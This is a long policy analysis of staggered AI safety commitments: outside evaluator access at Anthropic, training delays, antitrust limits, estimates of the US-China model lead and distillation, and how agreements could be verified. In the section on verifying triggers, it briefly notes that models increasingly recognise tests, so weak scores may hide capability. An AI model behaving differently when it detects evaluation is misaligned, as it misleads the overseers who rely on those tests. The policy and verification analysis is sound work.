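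On 15 October, Anthropic began to carry out its own promise by giving company hardware, office space and access to internal systems to six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without approval, although Anthropic may remove some kinds of information, such as customer data and certain details of how its models are built. METR can then say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal.

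UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access for evaluators, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the middle get less information than METR but can still publish without permission. Those at the bottom, such as the biological risk specialist SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish them. A company that signed the accord could presumably keep its pledge by giving an evaluator only the lowest level of access, so six signatures do not mean that six companies have matched what Anthropic gave METR.

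Even METR's access has limits. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, calls the commitment excellent but thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has provided full employee-level access. He attributes this to the cost and nuisance of letting outsiders in while protecting trade secrets. METR had been working inside Anthropic since August and reported in November on how fast the company's models were improving. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

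### Pauses and new models

In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI attributed the pause to its own safety and security work, not to Anthropic's example.

Anthropic meanwhile kept releasing products, launching Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Despite Hassabis's endorsement, Google launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, if Freedom Bunker's count is correct. In September a Google executive, Logan Kilpatrick, had said the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself, the development Amodei most wants to slow.

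On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that no developer would cross until researchers could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He did not propose a level or a starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Altman endorsed the idea.

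Eight days later, Amodei published his second essay and announced several steps that Anthropic was taking alone. The company had delayed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of text) from November to January. It did this to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Smaller research projects continued. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work and was moving more than a hundred others.

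Anthropic also began testing a 14-day version of the speed limit that Amodei wants in law. For 14 days, it keeps each new frontier model out of work on more capable successors. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic can therefore end them without breaking a promise.

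The same day, OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Like other triggers, this would bind the leader first. But Tech Trenches points out that the statement gives no number for any threshold, no timetable and no enforcement body.

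Brockman and Altman announced that OpenAI will publish its models' perplexity over time, which it can do without anyone's agreement, even though the figures are commercially sensitive. The company complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and publishing its own figures may encourage them to publish theirs. The race models differ on whether such openness makes a race safer. Fudenberg and Koh's case against hidden progress seems more relevant here, because OpenAI and Anthropic can respond to each other.

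A common limit would require several competitors to accept the same measure and the same number. Altman has explained to OpenAI's staff three proposals that the industry has discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that the company will find out how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree on one of them.

### What six weeks cost Anthropic

Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and about an eighth to a quarter of the six to twelve months that Amodei thinks separate American and Chinese models.

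The six-week pretraining delay would probably postpone danger much less than the 14-day wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated both effects with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. If other research continued during the delay, dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of two or three days later, which he thinks is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. These figures come from a speculative model with wide uncertainty, and the comparison between the two measures is probably more reliable than either estimate.

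If Lifland is roughly right, the delay would hardly slow the approach of dangerous AI, and Anthropic may lose customers because they could get the next model six weeks late. The 14-day wait would slow that approach more, and Anthropic could still sell the new model in the meantime. A leader that wants to go first without losing its market should therefore prefer limits on how it uses new models in its own research. However, outsiders will find it harder to see whether the company keeps to those limits, and the company decides which research counts as safety work and is exempt.

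The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants Congress to impose on everyone. The difference roughly indicates how much more restraint Anthropic would accept if its domestic rivals had to accept it too. Lifland estimates that a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of AI research by about two months.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent to $98.85 in early trading on 30 November, having fallen below their offering price of $83 the week before. The rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay, because MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in pretraining a new base model in its prospectus of 26 October, before the public could buy any shares. In the same document, it warned that safety measures "could slow our capability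 gains relative to competitors".

Investors did react to another passage in the essay. Amodei had written that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own for security reasons, and that Claude had made this faster, Mynavi News reports. Shares of Salesforce, Adobe and Workday, which sell software to businesses, all fell during the day, apparently because traders saw the change as a threat to software companies.

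### Older promises and their scores

Seven AI companies made eight voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more companies joined later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded all sixteen against a detailed rubric, using only what each had disclosed publicly. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. A company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would also score zero, so these low scores may reflect a lack of disclosure more than weak security.

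At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Twelve companies had published a framework by late 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the twelve on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where accidents are especially dangerous. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Most companies did not quantify the risk they would tolerate or specify the capabilities at which they would stop development.

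Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company could have reached 52 per cent by adopting the best practices already in the twelve frameworks. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and the idea spread widely within two years, but companies did not copy the strictest parts of one another's policies.

Both sets of scores are out of date because they predate Anthropic's February 2026 policy change, the White House accord and the embedded evaluators. A published framework may also be weak evidence of what a company does. Anthropic wrote one document to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept its own policy alongside it, which thezvi takes as evidence that a company will use one version to comply with the law and follow another.

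### Why there is no contract

If Anthropic and OpenAI both want a slower race, they could in principle sign a contract with tests, inspectors and penalties, but American competition law is one reason they have not. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms (the "rule of reason"), but they treat some kinds of agreement as illegal whatever the justification. These normally include agreements between competitors to limit output, and a joint pause takes the form of an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

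Felstead uses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how legal risk grows with the strength of the commitment. Under the scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until researchers have dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. The risk is higher if each company contracts separately with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses, because one company's failed test still limits another's output. A formal contract among the companies carries the most risk.

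A firm commitment, a duty to notify, inspections and penalties for defection would all deter cheating, but they create a legal problem because they would also help prove that competitors had made an agreement. Staggering the commitments would not avoid this, because a leader that holds back in return for a follower's later promise is still limiting its output by agreement. OpenAI's Charter raises a similar difficulty, since the company could stop competing on its own but could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent.

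A court might be lenient toward a safety agreement between AI companies. Unlike the usual justifications for limiting competition, the danger from advanced AI could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not party to any sale. But the Supreme Court has rejected a safety argument before. An association of engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work, and the Court held that this argument contradicted the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A company that lost such a case could owe three times the damages, and state prosecutors could sue even if the federal government approved the agreement. Companies may therefore avoid an agreement they could probably defend in court.

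There is also good reason to keep antitrust law strict, because a few companies dominate AI and a pause agreed among them could protect their position against newcomers. Felstead proposes narrower changes than a general exemption, such as letting competitors limit output for a fixed time when this demonstrably reduces a specific risk. Federal agencies could also replace the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, and they have since opened a public inquiry into the subject. The cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at stated capability thresholds, because companies that obeyed it would not be conspiring. The White House accord gives no such protection, but companies hardly need it there, since hiring an auditor does not limit what they sell.

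Competition law explains only part of what the companies did. It gives them a reason to make separate public pledges and to ask Congress for rules, but it does not prevent any of them from stating a precise threshold for its own models, delaying its own training or letting evaluators publish freely. OpenAI's failure to put a number on its proposed limits must have some other cause, perhaps that the measure is new or that a number would soon bind OpenAI.

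### Pulling rivals up or matching what is cheap

Amodei's argument that a careful company raises its rivals' safety standards rests largely on recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that candidates name whatever practice they think will please Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits want.

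OpenAI's promise of embedded evaluators fits Amodei's account well, because it came shortly after Anthropic promised much the same thing. The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 also fits, though governments pressed for both the frameworks and the accord. OpenAI can also influence Anthropic. Pachocki proposed perplexity as a measure on 22 November, and Amodei credited OpenAI for it in his essay eight days later, as Parekh notes.

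The evidence is also consistent with companies copying a rival's safety measures only when doing so requires little sacrifice. Evaluators take up staff time and may see trade secrets, but a company can admit them without delaying its models. Google signed the accord and went on releasing models while Anthropic postponed its training. The companies that copied Anthropic's framework left out demanding details that others had already adopted. By Lifland's estimates, even Anthropic's delay gained very little time, so other companies had little sacrifice to match.

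OpenAI's pause in September fits neither account, because the company described it as expensive and it did not copy anyone. Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause also fits both accounts poorly. Anthropic had set the example, but its rivals did not match the demanding part of its commitment, and this seems to have led Anthropic to weaken that commitment.

The evidence for all of this is thin. Amodei's two essays appeared eleven weeks apart, and by early December his rivals had had only a few days to respond to the 14-day wait. Most of the facts also come from the companies themselves. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see it begin. Even Tech Trenches, which is scornful of the whole exercise, accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

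The commitments rivals have matched so far suggest that a leader's example can get them to accept disclosure and outside review without a contract. There is almost no sign yet that it can get them to accept duties that slow them down. A rival that adopted its own waiting period before any law required one would be better evidence for Amodei's account than another endorsement. Anthropic will face its own test in January, when it has to decide whether its security is good enough to start training while Google's newest models are already on sale.

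## Estimates of how far followers catch up while the leader is slowed

Anthropic delayed its training by at least six weeks, but a grace period might last a year or more. If the race models are right, a leader will fulfill a duty alone only while it is ahead, so its lead has to outlast the grace period. How long the lead lasts depends on its initial size and on how fast the follower catches up once the leader slows. Researchers have measured the size of leads many times, but they can only estimate how fast followers catch up, because no leader has slowed down for long enough to measure it.

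### How far behind Chinese developers are

The usual method is to take a follower's best model, find the first leading model that scored as well, and count the months between the two releases. Epoch AI, a research organisation, does this with an index that combines many tests into one score. It finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 on the index and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6. Each score has an error of several points either way, so a difference of a month or two between estimates means little. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a more recent Epoch estimate that puts GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

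Most Chinese developers let anyone download their best models, so comparisons of these "open-weight" models with closed ones measure much the same gap. Shayne Longpre, a doctoral researcher at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that the gap was three to six months, citing Epoch. According to NDTV, the UK AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

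American government evaluators tested the same DeepSeek model and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. According to The Decoder, they placed it eight months behind and said the gap was widening. They also found cybersecurity to be one of the model's weaker areas, which is hard to reconcile with the British result. The Decoder adds that the evaluators probably have a political agenda.

MeriTalk's *US-China AI Model Gap Narrows as US Leads in Data Centers* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index, by contrast, called the gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026. But a percentage difference in scores doesn't measure time. If the best models all score near the top of a test, a lead of several months can look like two or three points.

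All the estimates in months are based on public releases. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead to account for models that companies keep internal, which would make the true lead about nine months.

The estimates also measure how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this from how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. A leader considering a grace period needs the second figure, which is a forecast. The two are equal only if the follower makes the same progress as fast as the leader did.

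### What drafting is worth

ChinaTalk's analysis estimates how far behind China would be if it could not draw on American work. Its main evidence comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk concludes that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not draw on American work.

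American developers now spend more than half of their computing power on reinforcement learning and related techniques, in which a model tries many approaches to a problem and learns from the ones that work. Distillation saves so much because it lets a follower train directly on the successful answers. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

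ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole is worth more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one form of it. New training data and practice tasks for reinforcement learning are expensive at first, but a developer that waits a few months can often buy them for much less. Followers also learn which methods work from published research, gossip and spying.

The evidence for the 6.5 months is thin. IFP relied partly on distillation experiments by DeepSeek. In one such experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. This shows that distillation works, but converting such a result into months of a national lead requires many assumptions.

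Some of the apparent support for IFP's estimate is not independent of IFP. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* repeats the estimate. Saif Khan told the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation, but he has written for IFP, and his current think tank grew out of it. The calculation also leaves out anything Chinese developers do better themselves, and if their own efficiency explains part of the missing 6.5 months, drafting explains less of it.

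### How long a slowed leader stays ahead

Suppose the leader is six months ahead and slows to 75 per cent of its normal pace. A follower that keeps its full pace gains a quarter of a month's progress on the leader each month, so the lead is gone in 24 months.

Now suppose that half of the follower's pace depends on the leader's, through drafting. That half also falls to 75 per cent, so the follower's overall pace is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75, or 87.5 per cent. It gains only an eighth of a month each month, and the lead lasts 48 months. In general, if *L* is the lead, *c* is the share of its pace that the leader gives up, and *r* is the share of the follower's pace that depends on the leader's, the lead lasts

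*L* / (*c* × (1 − *r*))

The table applies this to a lead of six months.

| Leader's pace | Follower independent | Half of follower's pace depends on leader | Three-quarters depends on leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| Halted | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |

On these figures, the leader seems likely to stay ahead through a one-year grace period unless it stops almost completely and the follower needs little help. But between American companies the lead may be only three months, which would halve every number in the table. Those companies also do more of their own research than Chinese followers, so the independent column probably describes them best.

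The formula may overestimate how long a halted leader stays ahead. In Gan's model, a follower with a diffusion share of 61 per cent (roughly, the part of its progress that comes from the leader's work) catches up in 9.1 months, while the formula gives about 15. This is probably because the follower's computing power keeps growing during the halt in Gan's model. A shortage of chips slows the follower most near the end, when it has little left to copy and must rely on its own research.

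The example also assumes that drafting supplies half of the follower's pace, whereas IFP estimated that distillation closes half of the gap. IFP's figures can still give a rough range for when a follower would overtake a leader slowed to 75 per cent of its normal pace. A follower that starts 6.5 months behind and keeps its full pace catches up in 26 months. One that has to do everything itself starts 13 months behind and catches up in 52. Overtaking should come after month 26, because drafting can bring a follower level with the leader but not past it, and before month 52, because the follower can use the models it built by drafting to speed up its own research.

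### Limiting inputs and delaying releases

ChinaTalk distinguishes release delays from pacing, which the government could impose by capping developers' computing power or restricting their use of AI to automate research. It predicts that pacing would use up part of the American lead, though probably not all of it, and that release delays would preserve the lead or even widen it. If that is right, the United States could regulate its own developers without first reaching an agreement with China.

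The argument that a leader could survive a cap on computing power is that each further step in capability takes several times more of it, so giving up a large share sets the leader back relatively few months. If a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, based on IFP's figures, each doubling is worth 3.25 months. The table shows where the lead would eventually settle after a cut if China's computing power stayed the same. The last two columns treat drafting differently because IFP's estimate could mean that drafting always closes half of the gap or that it always saves 6.5 months.

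| American computing power kept | Advantage over China | Lead from computing power alone | Lead if drafting closes half the gap | Lead if drafting saves 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| A quarter | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | None |

On either assumption, American developers could give up half of their computing power and stay ahead. This assumes a single cut, after which their computing power grows as fast as before. A cap that stops the growth would set them further back every year, as in the example of a leader held at 75 per cent.

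This arithmetic is of little use for judging restrictions on automated research, because past returns to computing power do not show how much AI will speed up research. ChinaTalk's conclusion is therefore better supported for a cap on computing power than for the kind of speed limit Amodei wants. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, think the risks justify preparing to slow down but are unsure that slowing down will be worthwhile.

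A release delay also slows followers that rely on the leader's releases. Epoch AI notes that even a company that immediately understood a new model's methods would have to run its own training, which might take three months. In the opening case, if the follower depended entirely on the leader's releases, its models would also come three months later, and the lead would stay at six months instead of shrinking to three. If half of the follower's progress depended on those releases, the lead would be about four and a half months.

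Delaying a release protects the lead only to the extent that followers learn from released models, and American developers have been trying to stop them from doing so. They now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data taken by distillers by 90 to 99 per cent. If that lasts, a delay will deny followers much less than it would have in 2025. ChinaTalk doubts that it will last. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. When a model writes software, followers can also see the code and most of the steps the model took, and they can check the code by running it.

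American developers would lose sales while they waited, but ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies would not necessarily gain them.

ChinaTalk draws on the AI Futures Project, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, and Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought for the design of a slowdown. The AI Futures Project has also proposed that the United States and China pause frontier research together for a couple of years. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* says this plan reads "a bit like a fairy tale". ChinaTalk's estimates matter most to people who agree, since they suggest how much America could do alone.

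IFP's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) proposes a design that fits a leader-first agreement fairly well. The government would set thresholds for when automated research becomes severely dangerous. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. The leader would reach the threshold first but could keep selling its products. The paper also recommends extending the lead over China before any slowdown and avoiding rules that systematically disadvantage the more careful companies and countries.

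### How followers could move faster

These estimates assume that followers carry on as they do now, but a slower leader might push them to do more research of their own. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he reportedly did so partly to avoid trouble with the White House and partly because he thought copying Claude could keep narrowing the gap but would hardly ever put ByteDance ahead. If other Chinese companies drew the same conclusion, less of their progress would depend on the leader during the slowdown, and the lead would run out sooner than estimated at the start.

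AI Under Heaven credits Chinese developers with leading the world in research on making models more efficient. ChinaTalk replies that American developers can adopt these methods too, and that companies with more chips can run more experiments. China's other supposed advantages look less important over a few years. Qian cites research showing that, of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. She also argues that China's plentiful electricity helps it run less efficient chips but cannot replace the advanced ones it lacks.

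A follower that stole the weights of the leader's best model would have that model's capabilities at once, however slowly the leader had been moving. The American think tank CNAS (2026) lists industrial espionage as one of three ways in which China tries to get round its shortage of computing power, alongside distillation and obtaining more chips. Release delays would make theft more valuable, because the leader would have several months of unreleased progress on its servers. The follower would still need its own chips to run the model widely and its own research to improve it.

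Followers can also catch up by gaining computing power, but this is slower. ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* gives a median estimate for October 2026 of about thirty million top-grade chips or their equivalent in the United States and about one million in China, plus nearly another million that China can use remotely. China has been importing about 90 advanced chipmaking machines a year, and at that rate it could approach America's output of AI chips within a decade. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expects China's own chips to come too late to matter by 2027. Growth in China's chip supply is therefore little threat to a one-year grace period, but it is a much bigger problem for the 48-month estimate. If the American advantage fell from 16 times to four over those 48 months, the lead from computing power alone would halve, even without a slowdown.

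Automated research could let the follower move faster than the leader's normal pace. Suppose the leader keeps to 75 per cent of that pace, partly by not using its best models for research, while the follower uses its own and reaches 150 per cent. The follower would then close a six-month lead in eight months. It would start from a good position, since ChinaTalk finds that China is closest to the United States in AI that writes software on its own, and AI research is mostly software work. China also seems to have drawn most on American models in this area. Of the 16 million exchanges with Chinese companies that Anthropic disclosed in February, about 13 million came from a campaign by the developer MiniMax that focused on such coding. However, the follower would need chips to run this research, and it has few to spare.

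### A short delay for everyone

A short delay that applied to everyone would avoid some of these dangers. Advocates of a phased slowdown argue that it would also hurt followers less than leaders. If every developer held its next release for two weeks, a follower six months behind would hardly notice, while a leader might lose two weeks of selling the best model available. Followers also have less revenue at risk. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours.

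If both developers must delay their releases by two weeks, the follower may lose more ground in the race than the leader. A follower that waits for the leader's new model before finishing its own gets that model two weeks late, then has to hold its own release for two more weeks. Its release comes up to four weeks late and the leader's only two, so the gap grows. Exempting the follower would leave the gap unchanged. The leader could therefore lose very little of its lead by giving a grace period on release delays to a follower that relies heavily on its work, provided the exemption ended if the follower stopped relying on it.

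### Measurements that would change the estimate

The new defences against distillation test how much drafting matters. If they hold and IFP is right, the gap should grow from six or seven months towards 13 over the next year or so. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that it could reach nine. If the gap stays the same, Chinese developers depend less on American models than IFP thinks, and the lead in the worked example would last closer to 24 months than 48. A wider gap would be harder to interpret, because it could also come from tighter US rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, which have reportedly led Zhipu to postpone releases. Comparing ByteDance with Chinese companies that still distil could help separate the two causes, if ByteDance's ban on distillation is holding.

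A better estimate of the lead would use the date a capability first appeared inside a company, not the date the public could first use it. Evaluators embedded in US companies could record those dates, and their records could replace ChinaTalk's guess of two extra months. A fair comparison would also require similar evaluators at Chinese companies.

An average across many tests may also be the wrong measure of a lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, argues that a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, for example by allowing a cyberattack the other cannot stop. A leader could be nine months ahead on a general index but only three months ahead in the skill it most fears a follower gaining. Its grace period could then last no more than three months.

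The largest uncertainty is how much AI speeds up a follower's own research. A developer could measure this by giving similar research projects to teams with and without its best models and comparing how long the work takes. If Chinese developers gained as much as in the example above, they would close a six-month lead before even a one-year grace period ended.

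## Which staggered duties can be verified

Most estimates of the lead rely on models that companies have chosen to release. A staggered agreement would need better evidence, because a developer's duties would depend on its position in the race and it could benefit from hiding its progress. How good the checks must be depends on how much a developer could gain or lose by cheating.

### How likely detection has to be

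Suppose a developer gains *G* if it breaks a duty unnoticed and loses *L* if somebody catches it. If the probability of detection is *p*, the developer can expect to gain (1 − *p*)·*G* and lose *p·L*. Cheating does not pay when *p·L* is at least (1 − *p*)·*G*, which is the same as

*p* ≥ *G*/(*G* + *L*)

If *G* is 2 and *L* is 8, *p* must be at least 0.2, so inspectors could miss four breaches in five and still deter cheating. Weaker penalties require much better inspection. If *L* were only 2, *p* would have to be at least 0.5. The repeated game described earlier produces similar numbers. Cheating for one period gains 2, and losing 2 in every later period amounts to a total loss of 8 at a discount factor of 0.8. But a developer that cheats in that game keeps its first gain even when caught, which raises the required probability from 0.2 to 0.25.

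Inspectors also have to detect cheating before the cheat gains a lasting advantage. Suppose they have a 5 per cent chance each month of finding a secret programme. In Gan's example, a follower needs twelve months to catch a halted leader, which gives the inspectors a 46 per cent chance of finding the programme in time. A follower that has already matched the leader's computing capacity needs only 4.4 months, which cuts the chance to 20 per cent. If the leader then takes a month to restart its own research, the inspectors have only 3.4 months and a 16 per cent chance, which is too low to deter the cheat. A follower that adds chips during its grace period therefore gives the same inspectors less time to catch it.

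False alarms are a further problem. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that a failed check does not show whether the cause was cheating, a random hardware fault or a mistake in the checking software. If each check had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, an honest developer that went through fifty checks a year would have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one. Treating every alarm as a violation would soon destroy the agreement, but excusing them all would let a developer that cheated blame a false alarm. The article recommends testing the system to learn which false alarms are common and what causes them. The parties could do this during the grace period, before an alarm could put the follower in breach.

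### Rank, triggers and limits during the grace period

When every party takes on the same duty on the same day, inspectors only have to check whether each one is keeping it. Under a staggered agreement, they may also have to establish who is leading and who is following, whether the follower has reached the trigger for its duty, and whether its work before then complies with the agreement.

If the text names the parties and gives each a start date, the negotiators settle the ranking once. If it exempts any developer that is far enough behind, developers can gain by appearing further behind than they are. Suppose a developer more than three months behind gets a year's exemption from testing. One company is two months behind, but it keeps its best model private for four months. Its best public model then looks six months behind, so the company qualifies. It loses four months of sales of the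 private model but can still use it for its own research.

A longer grace period makes a false ranking more valuable and so harder to deter. In the repeated game, each period of exemption is worth 2 to the follower, so a year of four quarterly periods is worth about 8, ignoring discounting. If the company loses 8 when caught, inspectors need a 50 per cent chance of exposing the deception to deter it, compared with 20 per cent for a single period.

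The leader, by contrast, has an incentive to exaggerate the follower's progress so that the follower's duty begins sooner. Even government evaluators can disagree about the ranking, as the British and American ones did when they assessed DeepSeek V4-Pro.

A capability trigger has the same weakness as a capability ranking. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do, and that models increasingly recognise tests. A poor score therefore does not prove that a model is below the trigger. Training compute is easier to check, at least on chips that the inspectors know about, and a calendar date needs no measurement. An agreement could start the follower's duty on a fixed date, or earlier if the follower trains a model with more than a stated amount of compute, so that hiding a model's capability would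 not delay the duty.

Limits on the follower's work during the grace period require monitoring from the first day. In the opening case, the follower might be free to release untested models for a year but have promised not to add chips beyond a cap. If inspectors arrived only in month thirteen, the follower could have spent the year moving chips to unregistered sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, explain that if the authorities track every new chip, they have to search for hidden ones only once, when a state joins. They lose that advantage if a follower joins in January and registers its chips the following January. The parties can stagger the duty, but monitoring should start for both at the same time. The grace period is then somewhat less attractive to the follower, which has to admit inspectors a year before its main duty begins.

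### Inspectors, proofs and hardware

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers published by the Safe AI Forum, discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as three complementary approaches to checking an agreement. According to the paper, the methods vary in maturity, and practical arrangements will require more research and testing. It also considers how governments can turn their goals into concrete, checkable claims. A goal such as "develop AI carefully" would need to become a claim such as "no model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP goes on sale before three months of testing".

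Oversight relies on people, such as auditors, inspectors and whistleblowers, who can confirm what a company's staff do, what its records contain and how it makes safety decisions. Much of this is well established in other industries. For example, Scher notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Securities and Exchange Commission offers whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. But a right to inspect may go unused. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and that state cannot refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

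Without special tools, an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about what the computer is doing, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford.

Proof-based methods use cryptography to provide some of those tools. Lawfare describes how one party can run an agreed program on its private data and show the other only the result, with evidence that the right program ran on the right data. A developer might use this to prove that it ran an agreed safety test on the model it is selling. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong argues from a Chinese perspective for such methods and for tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what actions it took.

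A proof about one computation cannot rule out another computation on undeclared chips. According to the Oxford group, some recent Nvidia chips already allow such proofs on a limited scale when the data is not very sensitive. Protecting extremely sensitive data would require serious investment in data-centre security.

Infrastructure-based methods look for the chips, power and buildings that AI needs. Satellites and electricity records are mature methods, but they show only that a data centre exists, not what it is doing. Hardware-enabled guarantees would add that information. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a design in which each AI chip comes with a small guarantee processor that can make verifiable claims about the chip's past work and restrict its future work. The processor could confirm that a chip took part only in permitted training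 runs, or stop it from joining a larger one.

Both sides would have to trust the device's design, watch the factories that make it and keep a register of chips. Commercial security features are unlikely to be good enough, because their designers expected weaker attackers than governments. If rivals could not agree on a design, each could supply one of two processors, and the chip would lock whenever the processors' outputs differed. According to the paper, a basic system could grow fairly quickly, but a very reliable one would take longer.

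It also suggests testing one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random. If an attacker had tampered with 1,000 of them, there would be a 63 per cent chance that the sample included at least one. Assuming that the tests always recognise tampering, altering about 220 devices would carry the 20 per cent chance of detection in the earlier example. Sampling therefore works fairly well against a large secret training run, which needs many chips, but offers almost no protection against the theft of a model, which may require only one altered device.

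### How much computing power a state could hide

Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could control chips at known sites, cutting the power as a last resort. They also think authorities could track new chips, because a handful of companies make most of them. The hard part is finding existing chips at undeclared sites.

Satellites can usually find a data centre with about 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, because it uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that level. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits into a twelve-metre shipping container.

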